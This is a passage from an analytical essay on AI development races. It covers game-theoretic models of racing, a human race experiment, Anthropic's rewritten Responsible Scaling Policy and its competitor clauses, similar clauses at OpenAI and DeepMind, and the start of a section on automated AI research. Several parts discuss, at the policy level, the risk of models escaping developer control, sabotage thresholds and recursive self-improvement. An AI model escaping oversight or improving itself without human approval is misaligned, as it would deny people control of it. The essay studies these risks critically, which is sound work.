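The formula gives the frontier argument some support, since a longer lead makes the winner safer. But all the teams in the model have the same values, and how careful a team is depends entirely on its position, so the risk is the same whichever team is ahead. Someone who wants to defend a particular lab has to add the assumption that its character differs from its rivals'.

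Suppose, under the same scoring rule, that a careless rival always picks a safety level of 0.2, whatever anyone else does. Another team can beat it only with a safety level below 0.2 plus its own lead. A careful developer with a lead of 0.3 can win at just under 0.5, which reduces the chance of disaster from 80% to about 50%. A developer that is 0.1 behind can win only at a safety level below 0.1, which makes it more dangerous than the rival it wanted to forestall. On these assumptions, the argument works only for a careful developer that is already ahead, because one that is behind has to skimp on safety to catch up.

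New labs usually start behind, as OpenAI did. A founder could reply that a lab with better researchers can take the lead without skimping on anything, and the model allows for this because capability and safety are separate in it. Anthropic's founders, who had led the work on GPT-3, could make this argument more plausibly than most. But the argument depends on the new lab being more capable than its rivals as well as more careful.

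Enmity is also different from thinking a rival careless. OpenAI's founders showed enmity when they worried that Hassabis might create an AI dictatorship, because they feared what DeepMind would do with an AI that worked. People who think a rival careless fear that its AI will not work as intended. Founders have often had both worries at once, and in the model enmity makes an accident more likely, because whoever is ahead must give up safety to stay there. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging teams into joint projects.

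### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the overall chance of disaster when each team's capability is random, with every value between 0 and a maximum µ equally likely. A larger µ makes skill matter more compared with skimping on safety, and the race becomes safer. With µ set to 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
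|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The percentages mean little because nobody knows what µ or *e* would be for AI. It is more informative to look at whether each change raises or lowers the risk. Going from two teams to five raises it in every column, and even a third team raises it from 67% to 75% at full enmity and full information. This counts against founding another lab, though in the model the new team is no more careful than the others. More teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take chances, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. At µ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

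Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. The firms in their model divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed and raises the risk of doom. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. But the economists also find that a cautious public entrant can improve matters in some circumstances. This is fairly close to the argument for a safety-conscious lab, except that a public body need not answer to investors.

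A more surprising result is that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Knowing that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gives a team a reason to take chances that it would otherwise lack. Yet frontier developers habitually announce each new model with test scores that show how it compares with its competitors.

Sharing some information can make a race safer. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that a racer who overestimates a rival may invest too much in capability, while one who learns that it is far behind may give up. In their model, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when a small lead is very likely to decide the race. If a rumour about Anthropic's chatbot did hurry OpenAI into releasing ChatGPT, better information about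 Anthropic's plans might have delayed the release.

### When a laggard gambles

In Armstrong's model, each team makes a single choice and the race ends. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe let the racers wait in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). They had states in mind and marked the paper as preliminary, but the model suits companies about as well.

Two rivals advance through three levels of knowledge over time, partly by luck. In each period a rival can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both. A rival that reaches the top level can deploy safely. A disaster lowers each side's payoff by 1, and losing lowers a side's payoff by *e*, which is again enmity. Because *e* is always less than 1, both would rather lose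 than have a disaster.

If enmity is moderate, or if the laggard has little chance of winning with its current technology, the laggard waits to deploy until it has caught up. The leader meanwhile deploys cautiously or not at all. In this case the risk rises as the gap closes. If enmity is high and the laggard's inferior technology is good enough to win with, the laggard deploys at once. The risk then falls if the laggard catches up, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. The most dangerous rival is therefore one that is behind, still has a decent chance of winning, and would hate to lose.

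A leader facing such a laggard may also take more risk, partly to finish the race before the laggard causes a disaster. This is the frontier argument, derived from explicit assumptions. The leader's reasoning is sound given the danger it faces, but acting on it adds to the danger of the race. Stafford and colleagues tried a version in which a disaster harms only the side that causes it. The leader in that version still wants the prize but no longer has this motive for haste.

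The paper opens with a historical case. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller calculated that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations were flawed, but some of his colleagues still worried about a catastrophe up to the first test in July 1945. The United States built the bomb partly out of fear that Nazi Germany would get one, yet it continued the programme after Germany surrendered, two months before the test.

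*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that making a technology safer can tempt the racers to deploy it sooner. This is uncomfortable for careful labs, because safety research is a large part of their defence. In one example, with an enmity of 0.3, both rivals deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage if the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17%. Above about 20%, they can settle on deploying only a weaker version, and only once the laggard has caught up. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make the race as a whole more dangerous, even though each attempt would be safer.

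This effect is weaker when enmity is high, because bitter rivals deploy their most powerful versions anyway, and it is better if those versions are safer. Publishing safety techniques probably does the most good in a hostile race. In a less hostile one, a lab might do better to hold back a partial improvement until it has a much larger one.

### A race played for money

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 finished. Each participant ran an imaginary company and raced it against another participant's. In every round, each chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half.

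Unsafe also paid better straight away. Two players who both chose Safe earned 1 unit of game money each, and two who both chose Unsafe earned 2 each. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which every round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. But the winner, and only the winner, risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

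| Maximum setback risk | Participants analysed | Unsafe choices after round 1 | Expected earnings if both always play Safe | Expected earnings if both always play Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 59 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 59 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 59 | 6.8 |

People chose Unsafe more than half the time, even when two players who always chose it could expect to lose most of their money. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that participants would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found practically no difference (0.03 of a standard deviation). They had also predicted that people's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would affect how they played, but it did not. The 10% treatment, which the researchers added later, produced more Unsafe play than the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, a difference that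 only just reached statistical significance.

The findings behind the paper's title come from analyses that the researchers devised after these predictions had failed. Participants' odds of playing Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if their opponent had just played it, depending on what else the analysis took into account. Part of this may be because some pairs played more aggressively than others throughout. In the preregistered analysis, which allows for such differences, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the effect narrowly missed significance.

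The evidence about falling behind is weaker still, and the paper's title considerably overstates it. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this effect was statistically significant in only one version of the main analysis. Among participants who had just played Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play it again.

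The finding that people respond to an opponent's last move is easier to believe because, as Fernández Domingos and Han point out, earlier experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas have found the same thing many times. It also matters more for the frontier argument. A rival that copies unsafe conduct may also copy safe conduct, and in that case its 80% chance of crossing would fall if the developer abstained and could show that it had.

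The payoffs help explain why Safe play was still hard to sustain. In the 60% treatment, a player facing someone who always played Safe could expect 59 units from always playing Safe and about 49 from always playing Unsafe. Against someone who always played Unsafe, the player could expect 27 from Unsafe and only 5 from Safe. With only these two strategies, the game is a stag hunt. But a player could also win by half a step by choosing Unsafe once and Safe from then on, with a setback risk of only about 7% in a nine-round race. When one small breach can decide the race, players have little reason to rely on trust unless each can respond to a breach quickly.

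The experiment applies only loosely to companies. Most participants were in their twenties or thirties, could earn a bonus of at most £5, and had no staff, customers or regulators to consider. Every treatment included a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without one. The players also suffered their own setbacks, whereas most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the company. Companies might therefore be less cautious than the participants, though they might equally be more cautious, since an executive has months to think and a reputation to lose. Han received funding from the Future of Life Institute, but he and his co-author reported their failed predictions plainly.

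### Where real companies differ

The players in the experiment could see every choice their opponent made. The second team in Armstrong's model likewise has to know how careful the leader is to tell whether overtaking is worthwhile. Companies know much less about each other. They can read a rival's safety policy and test the models it releases, but they can't watch it train the next one, so they have to guess how careful it is. A company has less reason to be cautious if it expects no credit for caution that nobody can see. The LessWrong post describes verification as the hard part of any agreement for much the same reason.

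Armstrong's model also has a single finish line, as does the post, which assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any other. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard can win, but the race still ends with the first success. They acknowledge that a race in which the laggard eventually gives up would work differently, and expect that corner-cutting would then peak just before the laggard gave up. Commercial AI has so far been a series of releases, none of which has ended the competition. Losing one round is therefore less disastrous, which weakens the reason to gamble, and winning one is less decisive. A developer that skimps on safety to get ahead has to decide whether to do so again for the next model, and how much safety work its lead allows depends on how long real leads last.

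The most important thing the models leave out may be copying. In Armstrong's model each team's capability is independent of the others', and in Stafford's each side learns at its own rate regardless of what the other does. In practice researchers change jobs, companies publish methods, and a successful product shows competitors where to invest, as ChatGPT did for Google. If crossing the line in the original example made the rival certain to follow, the risk would be 37%, compared with 24% for abstaining.

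Rivals can also copy safety methods, as Amodei hopes they will in a race to the top. Suppose the rival still crosses with probability 80% after the developer does, but has learned from the developer how to be more careful. Crossing then breaks even when the rival's own risk falls from 30% to about 19%, which is a demanding condition but not an absurd one. But if the developer could have worked out the same methods without crossing, and published them, abstaining would have carried a risk of less than 16%. To justify crossing, the developer would have to show that it could not have found those methods otherwise.

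## Company safety policies that relax when rivals do not follow

In the models of racing, a developer decides how careful to be after seeing or guessing what its rivals will do. Several companies have written down in advance how they would make that decision, in the same safety policies that contain their thresholds. They do this through competitor clauses, which make a company's duties depend on what its rivals do. The frontier argument is usually a loose claim, but once a company has turned it into a rule, readers can check what the rule permits.

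Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first policy of its kind, and in February 2026 Anthropic rewrote it to focus on the problem of rivals who do not follow.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It consisted mainly of conditional promises. If a model passed a certain level of capability, Anthropic would need a matching set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. The ASL-3 safeguards, for example, are mainly meant to stop people of modest means and expertise from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. They include classifiers (programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers) and protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or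 delay the deployment of new models", a passage quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a mostly critical review by Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows the industry closely.

Anthropic's promise always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), written by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund at the research organisation GovAI, traces how it grew. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover any developer that had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that it would add little to the danger, but it would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press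 the US government to act.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the promise when it took effect on 24 February. Anthropic cited a collective action problem, in which everyone would be safer if all developers held back but a developer that holds back alone achieves little. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, those others "would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

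As before, *a* is the risk a developer adds by taking part and *b* is the risk it removes. The old policy limited *a*, while the new one lets Anthropic weigh *a* against *b*. The frontier argument calls for this comparison, so the rewrite brought the policy into line with the company's reason for existing. But although Anthropic can inspect its own safeguards, it has to guess how other companies would behave without it, and *b* depends largely on that.

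### What Anthropic will do alone

Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Version 3.4 (July 2026) has four thresholds.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| AI can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
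| AI can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and warn policymakers about specific threats | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security that could resist most state-backed thieves |
| AI has enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe likelier | Describe the models' abilities, the monitoring and the level of risk in public reports | Make a strong argument that such sabotage will not happen |
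| AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, keep central records of AI development, test the models' behaviour, and publish the findings with outside review | Make a strong argument covering state-backed attackers, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and models with dangerous goals |

The two columns are similar in the first row, and Anthropic expects to meet that recommendation continuously. They differ widely in the last row, where Anthropic promises research, records and reports but does not promise that anyone will be safe from the model before it goes ahead. The recommendation is roughly what the old policy would have required Anthropic to do on its own.

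Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with a high standard and could lower it if rivals were careless. It now begins with a lower standard and will raise it if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. The two arrangements might produce similar results if every company knew exactly what the others were doing. But a company often can't tell how careful its rivals are, and when Anthropic is unsure, it now stays at the lower standard instead of the high one.

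In return, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the models it sells and its most significant internal ones, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding public goals. In February 2026, for example, it gave itself until January 2027 to develop a method of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons classifiers that would match the participants in its bug bounty program. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it finished in October, after comparing an automated system with several months of bug bounty results. Anthropic assessed its own work, but it had set a measurable target and a deadline in advance.

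### A rival two months behind

An appendix to the policy describes three situations in which competitors' conduct creates a duty for Anthropic. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that pass the automated research threshold in the last row of the table. Models pass it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include automation.

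If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

If instead there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall standard, delaying as needed.

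At any level of capability, Anthropic will also make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard that clearly works better and that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. It does not promise any delay for this.

Suppose that Anthropic reaches the threshold and a rival with weak safeguards is two months behind. Anthropic has no duty to use its lead for safety, because a competitor may soon have such a model. It has no duty to match its competitors, because not all of them are careful. And the rival has no better safeguard to copy. None of the three situations therefore obliges Anthropic to wait, although this is one of the most dangerous positions it could be in.

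Anthropic would still be free to wait. Its page of policy updates records an April 2026 clarification that it may pause whenever it thinks it appropriate, and in the appendix it says it would strongly consider doing so. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But in the example, the company's leaders at the time would make the decision, and a policy written in advance was supposed to avoid that.

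The outcome depends on the rival. If the rival were two years behind, Anthropic would have to hold back and use the time for safety work, but only while its lead remained significant. If that work needed eighteen months and the lead was only a year, the duty would lapse before the work was finished. If the rival were careful, Anthropic would have to be at least as careful. But if there were two rivals, one careful and one careless, the careless one would be enough to remove this duty, because it requires strong evidence that all rivals are careful.

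A more troubling case involves two careful developers with this same policy, each of which would gladly delay if the other did. Neither has finished its safeguards, but neither has to wait, because neither is clearly ahead or can yet make the strong safety argument that would oblige the other to match it. This is the stag hunt described earlier, and the appendix does not solve it, because each company's duty begins only after the other has become safe. A clause promising to delay if the other company delayed at the same time would come closer.

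Anthropic calls these commitments high-level and limited, and admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, regards the appendix as mostly a signal of intent, with little potential for good or harm. Judging by the example, his assessment seems about right.

### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky thinks the new policy is better than the old one, not just a sad necessity. In 2023, before he joined Anthropic, he helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, develop the idea of such policies. He hoped they would push companies to build safeguards quickly, give lawmakers practices to copy, and produce some agreement about the risks. He says that getting careful companies to stop while others continued was never a central aim.

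Karnofsky begins with targets that nobody could reach. The old policy implied that models near the higher thresholds would need protection from the best-resourced states, and he reports that the company's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Anthropic (2026), announcing the rewrite, cites the research institute RAND's judgement that the highest of RAND's security levels is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. ASL-3 had been difficult but feasible, and it got people in many parts of the company to work on it urgently, whereas the next level felt abstract. Karnofsky saw staff having to choose between desperate long shots and ordinary incremental work done in the hope that the deadline would not arrive. He thinks a target should be ambitious but achievable if it is to change what people do.

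This is a good argument against using an impossible standard as a work plan, but a weaker one against having the standard. Most safety rules contain requirements that some operators can't meet, and those operators aren't allowed to operate. Karnofsky still has to explain why a company that can't secure a dangerous model should build it anyway, and for that he has to rely on the argument about rivals.

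He also describes pressure on the company's risk assessments. Declaring that a model had passed one of the higher thresholds could have obliged Anthropic to stop, at enormous cost and, he thought, with little benefit to anyone else. Everyone involved therefore had a reason to find that the model fell short. He does not believe Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he says he felt the pressure.

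On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold known as AI R&D-4, the ability to automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would have liked. Two weeks later, the new policy dropped that threshold and kept only a more demanding one. Karnofsky can say that this is exactly the strain he was worried about, while a critic can say that the company dropped the threshold just as its models reached it. The dates fit both interpretations, though the plan was older than the model, since Karnofsky had been pressing for the change for about a year.

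Karnofsky describes a grey zone in which a company can no longer show that a model is safe but could not yet convince others that it is dangerous. His example is biological weapons. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company cannot argue that the risk is low, but passing a test does not show that an amateur could really make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the result was ambiguous, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time it finished. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, and nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks that if it had stopped work at the first sign of doubt, most people would have seen this as a false alarm.

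The grey zone is real, but its importance depends on who has the burden of proof. The Beijing red lines statement puts the burden on developers to demonstrate that a system would not cross a line. By that rule, a company that can no longer show that its model gives little help with biological weapons has already failed, even if the danger is unproven. Karnofsky describes a world where those who want to stop have to prove the danger, and he is probably right that we live in that world. A frontier company has some power to change this by stating publicly that the burden should fall on companies like itself.

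Karnofsky expects that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity rather than a warning. The pause might even help them raise money and recruit. He doubts that these companies would prefer a world in which nobody raced, so he does not accept that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. He adds that whoever is winning a race can most credibly propose a draw, while a company that has dropped out may seem to want only to hold the others back.

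This last point gives a leader a reason to keep leading until it makes such a proposal, but no deadline for making one. The prediction about rivals repeats the replaceability premise. Karnofsky understandably declines to name the companies he has in mind, but this makes the claim hard to check. He accepts that a pause by one company could sometimes be right, and has written privately about when. He objects to promising a pause in advance because he doubts that anyone can specify the right conditions.

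### What the critics say Anthropic gave up

Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic should not have followed an unworkable policy merely because it had published one, and he credits the company for announcing the change before it needed to. But he objects that other people had relied on the promise. When someone complained in an online discussion that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz also quotes Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, conceding that the company and many of its staff had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this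 showed poor judgement.

Karnofsky's critics generally exempt him from this charge because he had been more guarded in private. One exception is a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *responsible scaling policy v3*, who notes that he once wrote a report called *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

How people acted on the policy matters more than whether it was ever fully a promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, argued to Thomas that Anthropic had used the policy to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments might have considered stricter rules. Thomas accepted that it had played some part in recruitment but disputed the point about regulation. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is even partly right, Anthropic benefited from the promise and kept those benefits after dropping it. This also repeated a pattern, since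 some of the same people had earlier believed that Anthropic would not advance the frontier.

Mowshowitz also objects to Karnofsky's wish that people would judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that weakening a commitment is bad in itself. He argues that no court could enforce the old policy, so anger was the only penalty for breaking it. A company that asks people not to be angry about broken commitments is asking them to give up the only thing that gave those commitments any value. Mowshowitz concludes that the new commitments are statements of intent. He also wrote that he would publicly admit he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant harm to its own interests.

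Williams and Freund's view was rather negative at first but became more favourable. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and stopped, but by its own account it would then have lost its place at the frontier. It could have kept the promise and later used the exception, but that would have given it a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why, and offered something in its place. Williams and Freund think the third option was best, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

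They still think that it matters, because a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic considered the danger serious. A report that calls the risk unacceptably high while justifying a release will not have the same effect. They add that Anthropic could have bound itself in less burdensome ways, such as setting a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or requiring the board's approval for every model above a certain level. And if Anthropic faces a collective action problem, by its own logic it should campaign harder for regulation than it has.

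I think that last criticism is the strongest, because Anthropic can't answer it by pointing to its rivals. Whatever its competitors do, a company can still campaign publicly for a law that would bind them all.

### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's two main American rivals already had clauses about competitors in their own policies before Anthropic rewrote its policy. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability, the framework's two threshold levels, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer.

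Google DeepMind was vaguer in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which set no conditions like OpenAI's. The company described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, since some of them do little good unless everyone adopts them, and wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. A year later, Anthropic's division between plans and recommendations looked quite similar, though Anthropic also listed things it would do regardless.

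OpenAI's requirement of confirmation is important because it lets the company relax its policy only after a rival has gone first. Anthropic's 2024 clause also applied when a rival was about to pass a threshold, so two companies could each have relaxed their policies because they expected the other to go first. The weakness of OpenAI's rule is that OpenAI itself would do the confirming, when it had a strong commercial interest in the answer.

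OpenAI's 2018 Charter had instead promised that the company would stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI made this promise because it worried that a race in the late stages of AGI development would leave no time for precautions.

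Unlike later competitor clauses, which let a company do less on safety because a rival is careless, OpenAI's Charter would have the company give up the race and help a rival that is careful. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this amounts to merging two teams and removing the enmity between them, and both changes make a disaster less likely. But OpenAI would have to decide that a competitor was careful enough to help, and founders in this field have tended to conclude that their competitors were not. The more firmly a company believes the care premise about itself, the less likely it is to decide that a rival qualifies.

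### When one crossing excuses the next

Most of these clauses rest on marginal risk, the risk that one developer's model adds to what other developers' models already create. This measure has some merit, because if a criminal can already get the same help elsewhere, refusing it achieves little and may inconvenience honest users.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a careful developer's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at some serious misuse, and a careless rival then releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 50%. Out of 1,000 attempts on each model, 50 succeed against the careful developer and 500 against the rival. The careful developer could then relax its safeguards until they stop only 60%, letting 400 attempts succeed, and still be more protective than the rival. It could truthfully say that most of the people behind those 400 attempts would have gone to the rival anyway.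 A third developer can reason the same way, and one careless release has then lowered the standard of the whole industry.

If two companies relax their safety policies because of a careless rival, the policies can also stay relaxed after that rival improves, because each company can cite the other's relaxed policy as the reason to keep its own. OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective would prevent this, since two companies cannot each be more protective than the other. It would not prevent the initial fall from 95% to 60%.

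Anthropic has no such requirement and relies on procedure instead. If the risk from AI across the industry is high and marginal risk is part of Anthropic's case for going ahead, the company must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, state the benefits of proceeding, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms, even where its own contribution is small. These conditions would make a bad decision embarrassing and slow it a little, but they would not rule it out, and Mowshowitz doubts that the Trust would resist much.

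The reasoning suits some dangers much better than others. If one model can already help with a weapon, a second that can do the same may add little risk. But each model that might escape its developers' control adds a risk of its own, because it could escape whatever the other models do. If five developers each run an independent 2% risk of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one of them does is about 9.6%, and the fifth has added nearly as much as the first. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the new policy by describing a scenario in which others go ahead and "we're not actually contributing any additional risk". That could be roughly true for misuse, but for loss of control, the danger that led people to found these companies, it would be true only if Anthropic's models were themselves safe.

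Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis in terms of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Calling these risks unavoidable assumes that they would exist whatever Anthropic did. That is true of rivals' existing models, but their next models may depend partly on what Anthropic releases first.

### How long leads last

The duty to delay when Anthropic is ahead matters only if leads last long enough to use. Some past leads were long. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and almost a year passed before Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rivalled it. Later leads were shorter. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and about four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model that anyone could download. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best downloadable models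 trailed the best models overall by about three months on average.

Downloadable models matter here because users can remove their safeguards and because DeepSeek got an F on the safety index described earlier. The example of a rival two months behind is therefore plausible. If leads stay this short, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up.

Release dates are an imperfect guide to the size of a lead. Companies use their strongest models internally for some time before selling them, so the real gap may be wider or narrower than the public one. Leads might also grow once AI does most of the research, because a developer that was slightly ahead could then move further ahead. The duty in the appendix would begin at about that point, so it may matter more than past leads suggest.

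In October 2024 Anthropic reported that its teams were already building the ASL-3 deployment safeguards, and it activated them in May 2025. The level that proved feasible therefore took at least seven months, and a lead of three or four months would have covered about half of that. This supports Karnofsky's view that no company can meet the higher levels alone within its lead. It equally weakens the version of the frontier argument in which a careful developer has to reach those levels first.

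### Whether safety policies spread

Anthropic hoped its policy would start a race to the top, and it can point to some success. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that some companies have added classifiers like Anthropic's to guard against biological weapons. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies with such frameworks. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act now require developers to have such a framework.

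METR was also promoting safety policies to several companies, and governments obtained promises from many of them at the Seoul summit, so Anthropic was not the only cause of their adoption. But some company had to show that it could adopt such a policy and still do business, and legislators find it easier to require what companies already do. This evidence supports the influence premise more strongly than the safety index scores did.

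However, the practice that spread most easily was publishing a safety framework. SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. The law does not specify how safe a model has to be, and a developer may revise its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Anthropic meets the law through a separate compliance framework, so the penalties presumably do not apply to most of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The classifiers are better evidence of influence, because they take work to build and sometimes block legitimate customers. The promise to pause was the most burdensome part of the original policy, and it did not become an industry standard or a law.

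Weaker commitments may spread just as stronger ones do. Anthropic broadened its exception in October 2024, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI published their clauses within the next six months. They may not have copied Anthropic, since all three companies faced the same competition. Williams and Freund worry that other developers will use the 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding the reports and roadmaps that Anthropic offered in exchange. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz complains more broadly that a company that races towards superintelligence while setting an example induces its rivals to do both.

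Even perfect thresholds would not address how fast developers reach them. Anthropic seems to have accepted this. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company wrote in its roadmap of 19 October 2026 that rules against deploying dangerous models may need to come with measures on the pace of research, and it plans a framework for that pace by 15 January 2027.

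## Automated AI research and the proposed line on self-improvement

AI systems already do much of the research whose pace Anthropic hopes to govern. Taken far enough, this becomes recursive self-improvement, a repeating loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for the end of that process, when a system can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic says it has not reached that point, but that such a system could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for and might make people more likely to lose control of AI.

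The scientists who met in Beijing would forbid any system that can improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, while the Global Call's example requires only human authorisation. OpenAI and Anthropic are deliberately automating their research and publishing figures on their progress.

### An intern and a 26% share

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its goal, set the previous autumn, of having an automated research intern by that month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the intern as a system that can do clearly specified research under a person's direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It would work under human supervision on making models more capable and on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people would want.

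By mid-August, coding agents at OpenAI were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Before June, they had worked fewer hours than people did. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. But an agent's hour is not equivalent to a person's. Over the previous six months, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI's definition of an intern does not specify how often the intern must succeed or how much help it may have, and OpenAI itself judged that it had met the definition.

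Eleven days later, Anthropic published its own measure using Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The table also shows how each red line would apply if all the work of building a successor were done at a given level.

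| Level | What Claude does | Share in August 2026 | Beijing wording | Global Call wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below AL3 | Smaller contributions, or none | Under 10% | Allowed | Allowed |
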